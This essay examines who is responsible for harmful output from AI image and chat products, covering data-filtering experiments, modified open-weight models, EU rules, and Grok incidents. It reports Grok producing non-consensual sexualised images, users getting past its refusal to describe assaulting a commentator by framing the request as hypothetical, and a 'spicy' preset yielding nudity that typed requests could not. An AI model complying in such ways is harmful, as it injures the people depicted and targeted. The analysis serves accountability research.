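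Better detection might solve the problem for models that stay on a company's servers, but even a perfect filter would not protect an open-weight model. Creţu and colleagues simulated a perfect filter by asking Stable Diffusion 1.4 for Sprigatito, a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training. Neither the name nor detailed descriptions produced the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 images showed the character wearing glasses.

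The Pokémon test is also the clearest evidence here that models recombine what they learn, because the fine-tuning set presumably contained few or no pictures of Sprigatito in glasses. In the main experiment, some of the children the filter missed were probably wearing glasses, so the model may have been trained on that combination.

Removing images of children also made the models worse at some harmless tasks. A model trained on the filtered version of the larger dataset had more trouble drawing playgrounds, probably because that dataset contained only images with faces, and most faces in playgrounds belong to children. Filtered models also drew mothers as older, and those trained on the larger dataset more often made women look like paintings. A standard measure of image quality did not detect most of these changes. Switching to filters with fewer false alarms fixed some of the problems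 but introduced others.

The most drastic alternative is to remove all images of people from the training data. OpenAI did this for a version of GLIDE, and its researchers could not get that version to draw any people. This approach would prevent nearly all the abuses at issue, but few customers would want such a generator.

### Whether allowing adult images makes abuse imagery unavoidable

In a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against xAI, the plaintiffs allege that a model able to sexualise adults "cannot be prevented from creating CSAM of minors". They say this is why other companies try to block sexual images of every kind. If they are right, a developer that permits sexual images of adults cannot rely on later safeguards to prevent CSAM.

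The allegation is plausible for a model without safeguards. A model that has learned what children look like and what sexual images look like can probably combine the two. This ability is nearly unavoidable, since image generators are useful mostly because they combine familiar things in new ways. The developer chooses whether the model learns both, but the experiments suggest that today's filters cannot reliably remove either one. Creţu and colleagues could not remove enough of the images of children, and Stable Diffusion 2 could still make explicit images after its developers had removed much of the pornography.

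The evidence for this is indirect, because Creţu and colleagues used children wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse imagery, which they acknowledge is a simpler case. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and many children wear them in ordinary photographs, so abuse imagery may be harder for a model to put together. But they tested fairly small models of an old design, and larger models are usually better at combining learned concepts. An editing tool like Grok's also gets the child's likeness from the uploaded photograph, so removing children from its training data would presumably help even less.

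A company can still block a forbidden image after the model has made it, so "cannot be prevented" is too strong for a finished product. Suppose a model produces a forbidden image in 23% of attempts, and an output filter catches 94% of those. The user's chance of receiving one falls to 0.23 × 0.06, or about 1.4% per attempt, and reaching a 95% chance takes 216 attempts instead of 12. These numbers are only an illustration and assume that the filter's mistakes are independent. The system would still fall well short of the 20-year standard. But a company that sees dozens of blocked attempts from one account can close it and report the user, which changes to the model alone cannot do. Creţu and colleagues measured data filtering alone and left open how much it adds to other safeguards.

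Permitting adult images makes outputs much harder to filter. A company that forbids all sexual images needs a filter that recognises sexual content, and OpenAI's results for DALL-E 3 show that such filters can become fairly good. If the company permits them for adults, it also has to judge the age of a person who may not exist, and no program or human can reliably tell 17 from 19. It could block every sexual image of anyone who looks younger than, say, 30, which would block some permitted images but leave a wide margin for error. The plaintiffs' argument is more convincing if it claims only that permitting adult images removes the simplest safeguard and makes the company depend on a less reliable one.

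Whether to allow sexual content is an important choice, but it doesn't alone determine whether harm occurs. If an abusive image gets through because the company allowed sexual content and its age check then failed, the decision and the failure were both necessary for the harm. A ban doesn't guarantee safety either, since a few forbidden images got past the safeguards in OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5.

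Outsiders have little ability to check how well a company's age filter works, because a realistic test would mean trying to produce illegal images. The public mostly has to rely on proxy tests, company disclosures, and cases that come to light after the harm is done. The plaintiffs' claim is closest to the truth for an open-weight model, because neither output filters nor data filtering can stop a determined user.

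## Models that others modify or resell

Once a developer releases an open-weight model, other people decide what further training and filters, if any, it gets. Many of them never deal with the developer. Responsibility also spreads, though less widely, when a developer keeps its model on its own servers and lets other businesses adapt it or build apps on it.

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the customer uploads examples and the developer trains a custom version on its own computers for a fee. The customer pays again to use the result but never receives the parameters. The developer can therefore inspect the examples, test the custom version and withdraw it. Inspecting the examples is not enough, because the experiments on emergent misalignment showed that examples containing no violence can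 produce a model that generates violent content.

Other businesses build apps that pass users' requests to a closed model. The app company writes the system prompt, designs the features and decides who may sign up, and its users may not know whose model they are using. xAI was such an app company in August 2024, when Grok's images came from another developer's model, and critics allege that users later reached Grok through other firms' apps. The developer still processes every request and usually earns money from it, so it can hardly treat the app as unrelated to its own business. If either company's filter alone could have stopped a harmful image and both failed, each failure has a responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's scale.

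| Arrangement | Who holds the parameters | Who can filter the results | What the developer can do after misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Change later releases |
| Fine-tuning as a service | The developer | The developer and the customer | Withdraw the custom version |
| Closed model in another firm's app | The developer | The developer and the app company | Add a filter or cut off the app |

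### Models made to depict real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) provides the best count of harmful modifications. It covers Civitai and Hugging Face, two websites where people share models. The study counted all the models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which almost always meant that the model produced realistic pictures of a particular person. There were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, or about 430 times per model. Four in five were LoRA add-ons, which people can make cheaply on a home computer.

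Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, mostly actresses and musicians. The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 models had tags referring to Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Hawkins and colleagues also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux on the two sites, leaving out rarely downloaded ones. Flux is an open-weight image generator that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. About 2,080 of the versions were made to depict real people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion versions and 29% of the Flux versions. Of the versions made to depict real people, 96% depicted women.

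These counts are probably too low because people also share models privately, although some models may appear on both sites. The number of models meant for sexual images is less clear. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but they had a reason to be discreet because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and Google competes with open-weight image generators, but the counts rely on public data that others could check.

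The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse imagery, identified 6,310 AI-generated still images of abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The number of AI-generated videos it found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the video total depends partly on where its analysts look, and open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025.

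IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for people who make this material. On one forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 modified models, some of which imitated known victims of abuse. Members of such forums warned one another away from models that run on a company's servers, including Grok's, because the company might identify them. This is good evidence about dedicated offenders but not about everyone who makes such images, since a teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate is unlikely to belong to these forums. The warnings also suggest that a company's control over the running system deters people, whatever the model can do.

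### Whose ability it is

If a developer filters sexual images out of its training data and someone else restores the ability to generate them with a small add-on, one can reasonably argue that the ability still comes from the base model. An add-on made from photographs of one woman adds little more than her likeness. The base model can already render bodies, fabric and light, and combine them with a new face. It can do this even with subjects that were not in its training data, as Creţu and colleagues found when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a new Pokémon character.

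Almost any good image generator can readily learn a new subject, and people use this ability to draw their own products, pets and invented characters. A large share of the Flux versions depict real people, which may mean that some designs make misuse easier. Hawkins and colleagues point to Flux's better images and cheaper customisation. But Flux was also new, and may have attracted different users from the older Stable Diffusion models.

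The case against the modifier is simpler, because the modifier picked the woman, gathered her photographs and often named the model after her, apparently without asking her. The modifier therefore meets all four tests of responsibility, as does a user who requests a naked picture of a neighbour. Uploading the model increases the modifier's share of responsibility, because hundreds of strangers can then make pictures of her without training a model themselves. One Civitai account had uploaded 975 such models.

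Others see the harm as a foreseeable result of release, and this view has become stronger with time. When the first version of Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, its developers had no record of public misuse to learn from, though they could have anticipated it. By the time Black Forest Labs released Flux, people had been posting models that generate images of celebrities on Civitai for 21 months. The company had good reason to expect that Flux would be used to depict real women, even though it could not have known which ones.

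Even if a developer could foresee misuse, releasing the weights may still have been justified, because open release has benefits. The EU's AI Act credits open-source models with contributing to research, innovation and economic growth, and with making the technology more transparent. Much of what the public knows about harmful output depends on access to open models. Schramowski and colleagues had the Stable Diffusion model itself, so they could run it without its safeguards and measure unrequested nudity in its output. Nobody outside xAI can do the same with Grok. Small businesses can also adapt an open model without sending their data to anyone.

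A developer might add that withholding one model achieves little while similar ones are available. If either of two open models would have served the modifier equally well, Chockler and Halpern's method gives each release a responsibility of 1/2. This argument is weaker for a model that is clearly better than the rest. The number of new celebrity models on Civitai jumped in the month Flux came out, which suggests that older models were not equal substitutes. The timing alone doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump.

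These three positions are compatible. The modifier is chiefly responsible for a model that depicts a particular woman, since the developer did not choose her and could not have protected her specifically. The developer is responsible for how easy it made such models to produce, to the extent that it could have made this harder without giving up most of the benefits of openness.

### The one-third rule

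The European Commission (2025) had to draw a line between developers and modifiers for the AI Act, and did so in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A general-purpose model is, roughly, one that can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Its provider has legal duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy. Someone who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, its capabilities or the large-scale risks it poses. As a rough test, the Commission uses the amount of computation:

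computation for the modification > 1/3 × computation for training the original model

A model that needed 6 × 10²³ operations is near the top of the range for the guidelines' examples, according to PPC Land. Its threshold would be 2 × 10²³ operations. If a good home graphics card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, an hour of fine-tuning takes 3.6 × 10¹⁷, about 1/550,000 of the threshold. The card would have to run for over 60 years to reach it.

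A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²³ for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. Reaching even the lower figure would take the same card more than ten years.

Harmful modifications that use little computation fall below the threshold because it is based on the amount of computation used, not the purpose of the change. Adding one woman's face to a model can greatly affect her while barely changing the model's general abilities. The Commission wanted to spare ordinary businesses the paperwork required of developers, and it acknowledged that few modifications would reach the threshold at present. Even if a modification did reach it, the woman would gain little protection, since for most models whoever made the modification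 would only have to document it and the data used for it.

The Commission shifts duties to those who make large changes to a model partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the new risks. By the same reasoning, the original developer should remain partly responsible for common, well-known modifications, though the Commission does not draw this conclusion. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

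The guidelines also cover closed models. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's service, who controls the parameters may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer counts as the modifier. When a firm builds an app on another company's model, that company normally remains the provider of the model, and the firm may become the provider of the finished system. Both then have duties, which seems right because each controls something the other does not.

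*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes an alternative from Hacker and Holweg (2025), who would sort modifications by kind. They count system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, but extensive fine-tuning and jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards) as substantial. This would cover some modifications that the one-third rule misses because they use little computation. But someone would have to decide when fine-tuning stops being minor, whereas computation can be measured.

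In 2026, the Commission's AI Office published further answers to questions about modified models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that duties may shift depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made a more important change by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as the sale or release of any other system that lacks adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical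 modification".

This test depends on what a developer could foresee and prevent, so it suits harmful images much better than a count of operations does. People will still argue over which modifications are significant. Training an add-on takes some effort, but loading someone else's takes very little. Also, the ban applies to AI systems, so it may not cover a developer that publishes only a bare model.

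Britain prohibits adapting a model to make child sexual abuse material, or distributing such a model, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports in *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). Such a law applies because of the modification's purpose, regardless of its size.

### What the first developer can do

A developer can forbid abusive uses in its licence, and the Commission accepts that even an open-source licence may contain proportionate safety restrictions. But a licence does little to stop an anonymous person who has a copy of the model. It is more useful to websites that host modified models, if they are willing to enforce it.

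Hosts have enforced their own rules unevenly. When Hawkins and colleagues did their study, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, yet almost 200 of the Stable Diffusion and Flux models sampled from the site were of real people. The sample included nearly 1,900 such models from Civitai, though the two totals are not strictly comparable because the researchers used a different popularity cut-off for each site. Civitai's rule against suggestive portrayals covered the pictures on its site, so an uploader could comply by advertising a model with innocent pictures.

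Civitai was much stricter about abuse imagery of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce it, and the researchers found no models there for realistic pictures of minors. A host can evidently keep out much of what it decides to look for, though some of the blocked models may have been shared on private forums instead.

Filtering training data has worked poorly against people who fine-tune models. Hawkins and colleagues recommend stronger filtering of sexual material but expect only limited benefits, because local fine-tuning is easy and effective. They have similar doubts about watermarks, hidden marks that could show which base model made a picture, because people who run a model on their own computers may be able to remove them.

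A developer can also try to make the model itself resist modification. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, warning markers in the pretraining data of text models preserved most refusals through later training on mathematics. That training was harmless and was not meant to undo the safeguards. Someone who wants to remove them can keep trying on a private copy, and the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies that people already have. Withdrawing the model does not remove those copies either, as Runway's removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face showed. The developer therefore has to test, before publishing the weights, how easily others can undo its safeguards.

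## The same request put to different products

People who cannot retrain a commercial model can still send the same request to several products and compare the results. If one image editor undresses a stranger in a photo on request and another declines, products of this kind evidently don't have to comply. One clear refusal is enough to show this, provided the product could have made the edit. A refusal from a chatbot that cannot edit photos therefore doesn't count.

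If every product complies, the result is harder to interpret, because every company may have skipped the same safeguard.

Such tests compare whole products, which is their main limit. The developer of the editor that refused may have filtered the training data, trained the model to refuse, written a stricter system prompt or added a filter, and a user may not be able to tell which. The test can therefore show that a safer alternative existed, but not which decision made it safer. That is often enough to judge a company that made all those decisions, but it doesn't help divide responsibility when one company trained the model and another runs the product.

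### Requests that ruled out consent

After X announced restrictions on Grok's public images in January 2026, nine Reuters reporters tested what images the chatbot would still produce. Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* on 3 February, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* gives the results in detail. The reporters, six men and three women, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok invented stories in which the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed. In some stories, the person was also shy or a victim of abuse. The reporters did not request full nudity or sex acts.

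| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images | Share | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% | 70–90% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% | 53–80% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts. They are probably too narrow, because some requests were follow-ups in a conversation where Grok had already complied and so were not independent trials.

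The fall between the two batches can't be interpreted. If Grok had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. The second batch was also a different size, so it was not an exact repeat of the first. Reuters had meanwhile sent xAI its questions, and the company did not answer when asked whether it had changed anything.

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. These warnings did not reliably stop Grok, but it is impossible to tell whether they had any effect without knowing how many refused requests included them.

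These results concern private chats with Grok, not its public account, which no longer produced such images in large numbers. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) note in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that X's restrictions did not extend to Grok's app or website. Outsiders cannot count what people make in private, so a small test may be the only evidence they can get.

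The reporters put the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. The published results do not include the number of requests. If a product refused ten out of ten, its true compliance rate could still be as high as 26%. If it refused 55 out of 55, the rate is probably below about 5%. Either rate would be far lower than Grok's. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes how ChatGPT can transform uploaded photographs, so inability does not explain its refusals. Llama's refusals are weaker evidence because Llama models themselves produce only text.

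The rivals' safeguards also failed at times. Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, relays a WIRED report that users had got Google's and OpenAI's tools to produce such images from photographs of clothed women. The Reuters requests were also unusually easy to refuse, because a real abuser would seldom volunteer that the victim objects. But this makes Grok's compliance harder to excuse, because although checking consent may be impractical in general, here the user had already said that the person objected.

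A fair comparison would also include permitted requests, since a product that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful ones. OpenAI's trade-off across all topics also appears for erotic content alone. In 364 test conversations with only ChatGPT's filters active, 2.9% of outcomes broke the rules and 8.8% of permitted requests were wrongly refused. When the chat model could also refuse, violations fell to 2.1% and wrongful refusals rose to 11.6%. Some of the rivals' caution in the Reuters test may likewise have come with more wrongful refusals.

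### Staged scenes, hateful videos and invented lawsuits

Products also differ on false images that aren't sexual. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Grok allowed anything, ChatGPT allowed about half of the people, and OpenAI's video app Sora was highly restrictive. OpenAI also makes ChatGPT, so the gap between the two products probably reflects a decision rather than a lack of technical skill. OpenAI had tried to block all images of public figures in its DALL-E generators, but in March 2025 it chose to allow adult public figures in ChatGPT unless they opted out. It wanted to permit satire and other political speech.

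Safeguards against hateful and violent video have failed at several companies. Between August and October 2025, ADL (2025), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tried 50 antisemitic, hateful or violent prompts on Google's Veo 3, two versions of OpenAI's Sora and a model from the company Hedra. The tools produced videos at least 40% of the time. These shared failures make it harder to single out one company, though they could still have been avoidable. OpenAI's ChatGPT had refused all of Reuters' sexual requests, so the Sora results also show that a developer with strict rules for one harm can have weak rules for another.

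Counting the videos a tool produces is a crude measure, because some may not show what the prompt asked for. *VMDT* (2025), a set of tests for video generators, separately measures the share of requests that get past a product's refusals and filters and the share that result in a harmful video. The four open models it covers had no refusals or filters, so every request got through. When the researchers reworded the requests as more complicated scenes, the models made fewer harmful videos, probably because they could not follow the descriptions, so a weak model can look safe. Luma, the only closed model, was the safest overall, but both the model and its safeguards differed from the others, and either could explain the result.

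For false statements about people, the error rates discussed earlier differ widely between companies, but those tests mostly cover public facts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model, describes a test closer to the case of the town councillor. The developers tried to get the model to accept an invented lawsuit involving a real person, and checked whether it would write a biography that identified a private person correctly but got the person's life wrong. The model usually refused to write about private people, and it almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in a language with little training text. Since the same model behaved differently in different languages, its training in each language probably matters more than any general limit on language models.

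The developers decided not to block the release, partly because the model did better than other commonly used open-weight models. Its better performance is a reasonable sign that the other models could have been improved, but outperforming them is a weak standard for release. If all the alternatives defame people often, a model can do better than them and still defame people too often.

### How many images Grok made

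Small tests can't tell how many people received harmful images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days, from 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026. It took a random sample of 20,000 images, found that 12,995 were sexualised, and scaled this up to all the images Grok had posted in that period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the figures:

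12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of apparent children, which scales to about 23,000. A sample of 20,000 is large enough that chance barely affects the estimate of 3 million, but the estimate for images of children is less certain, with a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The classification is less certain than the sampling. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify the images and checked those of children by hand. The model had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that are sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the model flags. With that score, the true total would be near 2.7 million if the model found every sexualised image but also flagged harmless ones, and about 3.3 million if it flagged no harmless images but missed some sexualised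 ones.

CCDH's definition makes a bigger difference. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the definition covered realistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. The picture of himself in a bikini that Musk shared on 31 December would meet this definition. CCDH did not look at the requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from wholly invented images, or estimate how many people had consented. Three million is therefore an estimate of sexualised images, not of victims or non-consensual intimate imagery.

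Conger and colleagues counted 1.8 million sexualised images, including only images of women and covering nine days instead of eleven. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results. At least 41% of the 4.4 million images qualified. The shorter period explains little of the gap, because 65% of 4.4 million would still be nearly 2.9 million. Most of the gap comes from leaving out men and children and from classifying images more conservatively. The two counts are compatible. In a separate analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found minimal clothing in 53% of images.

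A study using a narrower definition and a later period found a very different number. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined 50,041 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok had made an image. They counted only cases where the user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of all the conversations examined. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Without them, the share is 2.94%.

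| Count | Period | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, real or invented | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December – 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February – 27 March | Requested sexualised images of real people | 3% of image conversations |

These figures use different definitions as well as different dates, so they don't show that the problem shrank by 95%. The human review also removed 42% of what the AI model had flagged, and the human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was intimate or showed a real person.

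None of these counts includes another company's product. ChatGPT and Gemini do not post their images in public threads, so outsiders can't draw a comparable sample. The counts measure how much harm Grok's public account spread, but not how often a rival would have complied with the same users. They do bear on what xAI could control, because Fontana and colleagues found that nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and xAI could have found and suspended their accounts.

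### Harmful output that nobody requested

Comparing products from one developer rules out some of the possible explanations for differences in their responses. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) compares Grok's app, its website and the @Grok account on X. Testers from the American nonprofit, which reviews media and technology for families, used all three from November 2025 to January 2026, with accounts for users aged 13 to 17. @Grok had looser limits than the app and was more tolerant of stereotypes, abuse and conspiracy theories. It also gave specific guidance on violence to a tester with a 14-year-old's account.

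The app and the account on X probably run the same model. If so, the difference comes from the instructions and filters around it, and xAI could have given the account the app's stricter limits without retraining the model.

Common Sense Media rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable". Its assessment gives examples instead of failure rates and tested only Grok, so the rating is not evidence that other chatbots are safer. The testers avoided sophisticated ways around the safeguards, so an ordinary teenager could produce the failures they describe.

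Some of the sexual content was unrequested. When the testers asked Grok for a picture of a "secretary", it produced images of women in revealing clothing, while "CEO" produced images of white men in suits. Older image generators had the same tendency by default, and OpenAI had already reduced it in DALL-E 3, so a remedy was known by 2026.

The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes a more serious case. In August 2025, the journalist Jess Weatherbed asked xAI's new image and video tool, Grok Imagine, for pictures of Taylor Swift celebrating at a music festival. The request did not mention nudity, but when Weatherbed turned one of the pictures into a video with the "spicy" preset, the video showed Swift taking off her clothes. Some other attempts produced only suggestive movement, but several ended with most of her clothes gone.

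A user who picks "spicy" has asked for something sexual, so the nudity was partly requested. But when Weatherbed asked for nude pictures directly, the tool returned blank squares. xAI had evidently blocked typed requests for nudity while offering a preset that could produce it. On pictures of children, the same preset added only ordinary movement, so the company could limit it for some subjects but apparently had not done so for a recognisable celebrity. One journalist's attempts can't establish a failure rate, but they are good evidence that this nudity depended on how xAI had designed the feature and not only on what the model had learned.

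### Testing a model without its filters

Separating the model's effect from the product's requires running the same requests through the same model with and without its filters. OpenAI came close to this with ChatGPT Images 2.0. It let the model generate images from prompts meant to produce forbidden content, then worked out which images its filters would have stopped. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before making the picture.

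| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke the rules, before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Filters would have caught | 658 | 406 |
| Would have reached the user | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |

Without filters, the standard mode produced forbidden images more than three times as often as the thinking mode. OpenAI explains that it had trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. With the filters on, the two modes would have seemed equally safe to a user, so a test like Reuters' would have missed this difference.

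The results can also be used to divide credit between the filters. In the standard mode, the check on finished images would have caught 598 of the 685 alone, and the check on requests would have caught 529. Together they would have caught 658, fewer than the sum of the two, because many images would have failed both. The Shapley method credits 363.5 of these to the image check and 294.5 to the request check. Removing the request check would let only 60 more images through, so a company that looked only at that number could badly underrate the check.

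Even the 22% partly reflects OpenAI's choices, since the company had already filtered the training data and trained the model further. It also depends on prompts that OpenAI picked because they were difficult, so it can't be compared with another company's figure. Small samples limit such tests too. In the later tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, 0.52% of sexual prompts led to a visible forbidden image with the larger new model, compared with 2.07% with Images 2.0. Those percentages would fit one such image and four such images from a set of only 193 prompts, and OpenAI reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

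A better design would run the same harmful and permitted requests through each company's model without filters and then through the finished product. If Grok's model and a rival's complied equally often without filters, the gap Reuters found would come from the filters. If Grok's model complied more often, xAI's training or instructions would be part of the cause, and changing only the system prompt could separate their effects. Only the developer of Grok, ChatGPT or Gemini can switch off that product's filters or let someone else do so.

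## What happened when a deployed system was changed

Companies run part of this experiment whenever they change a product already in use. Suppose a company edits the system prompt, adds a feature or loosens a filter while leaving the trained model alone, and harmful output then rises. The model can't account for the rise by itself, because the same model was running before. This is strong evidence that a developer choice made the difference, and the evidence gets stronger if output returns to normal once the company undoes the change. The model's properties may still have contributed, since another model might have reacted differently to the same change.

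Outsiders often can't tell whether the model stayed the same, because a company can replace it without saying so. The users may change too. If many people copy a request they have seen work, harmful output will rise even though the product handles each request the same way as before. Press coverage attracts more people who copy such requests and scares off other users. It also pushes the company to fix several things at once, so outsiders can't tell which fix worked.

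News coverage of a chatbot can affect its later answers. In July 2025, shortly after Grok made headlines by calling itself "MechaHitler", a new version sometimes gave its surname as Hitler because it had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" joke. xAI's fix was to instruct Grok not to trust the web or X about its own identity (Willison, 2025).

Google's Gemini provided an early example of a harmful change in February 2024. When users asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War or of America's founders, it produced historically inaccurate images of people of various ethnicities. Some users found signs that the product was adding words about ethnicity to their requests before they reached the image generator. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases where a range was plainly wrong. Older generators had erred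 in the other direction, for instance by drawing chief executives almost only as men, so the fault probably came from the correction rather than the model. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people and restored the feature months later with a new model, so the results before and after can't be cleanly compared.

### Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt. Grok then began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to users who had asked about other things, such as the streaming service Max. According to Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not say who had made the change. The replies had largely stopped by the next day.

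Few before-and-after cases are this clear. The users' requests can't explain the replies, which were about one narrow subject and started and stopped abruptly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that two computer scientists suspected the system prompt for a similar reason, since editing it is the way to change a chatbot's output very fast without regard for side effects. Changing a model's internals can also make it fixate on a subject, as Anthropic did on purpose in 2024 with a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Either method would be a change to the system, not an ordinary habit of the model. The word "unauthorized" matters inside xAI, but what matters to everyone else is that the company controlled access to the prompt.

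Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll that week. When The Decoder published *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), a later letter from members of Congress, states that xAI did attribute the remarks to that change. xAI promised checks to stop anyone from changing the prompt without review, but less than two months later the wrong instructions reached Grok again.

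### The antisemitic and violent posts of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". According to PolitiFact, the company added instructions that weekend to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a software update began giving Grok old instructions that xAI had discarded.

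The next day Grok praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames spread hatred of white people. It called itself MechaHitler, a name from a video game. Users also got it to write violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator on X, and to suggest how to break into his home. According to *MechaHitler*, a documentary video by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Grok at first refused to write about assaulting Stancil but complied when users made the request hypothetical. Stancil later reported seeing hundreds of posts about himself. xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

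xAI published its explanation that Friday night. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces it. The company had run "multiple ablations", which means removing parts of the instructions to see which ones mattered, and it blamed three lines. One said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way. xAI concluded that these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its "core values" and echo whatever extremist views were already in the thread. It described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", a phrase that Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes.

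xAI could do what no outsider can, which is to rerun the same model with and without each line. The company gave no numbers, so readers can't judge how large the effect was. But the explanation fits another observation. Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, a blog post written the day after, notes that by all reports the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public account did not. If both ran the same model, the difference came from the instructions or from the threads that the public account was reading.

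The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is too strong, however. An ablation can show that a line was necessary for the posts, but not that the line would have had this effect on any model. On 12 July, Musk himself wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports. Pretraining produces the foundation model, so Musk was blaming the part of the system that xAI had ruled out as the cause.

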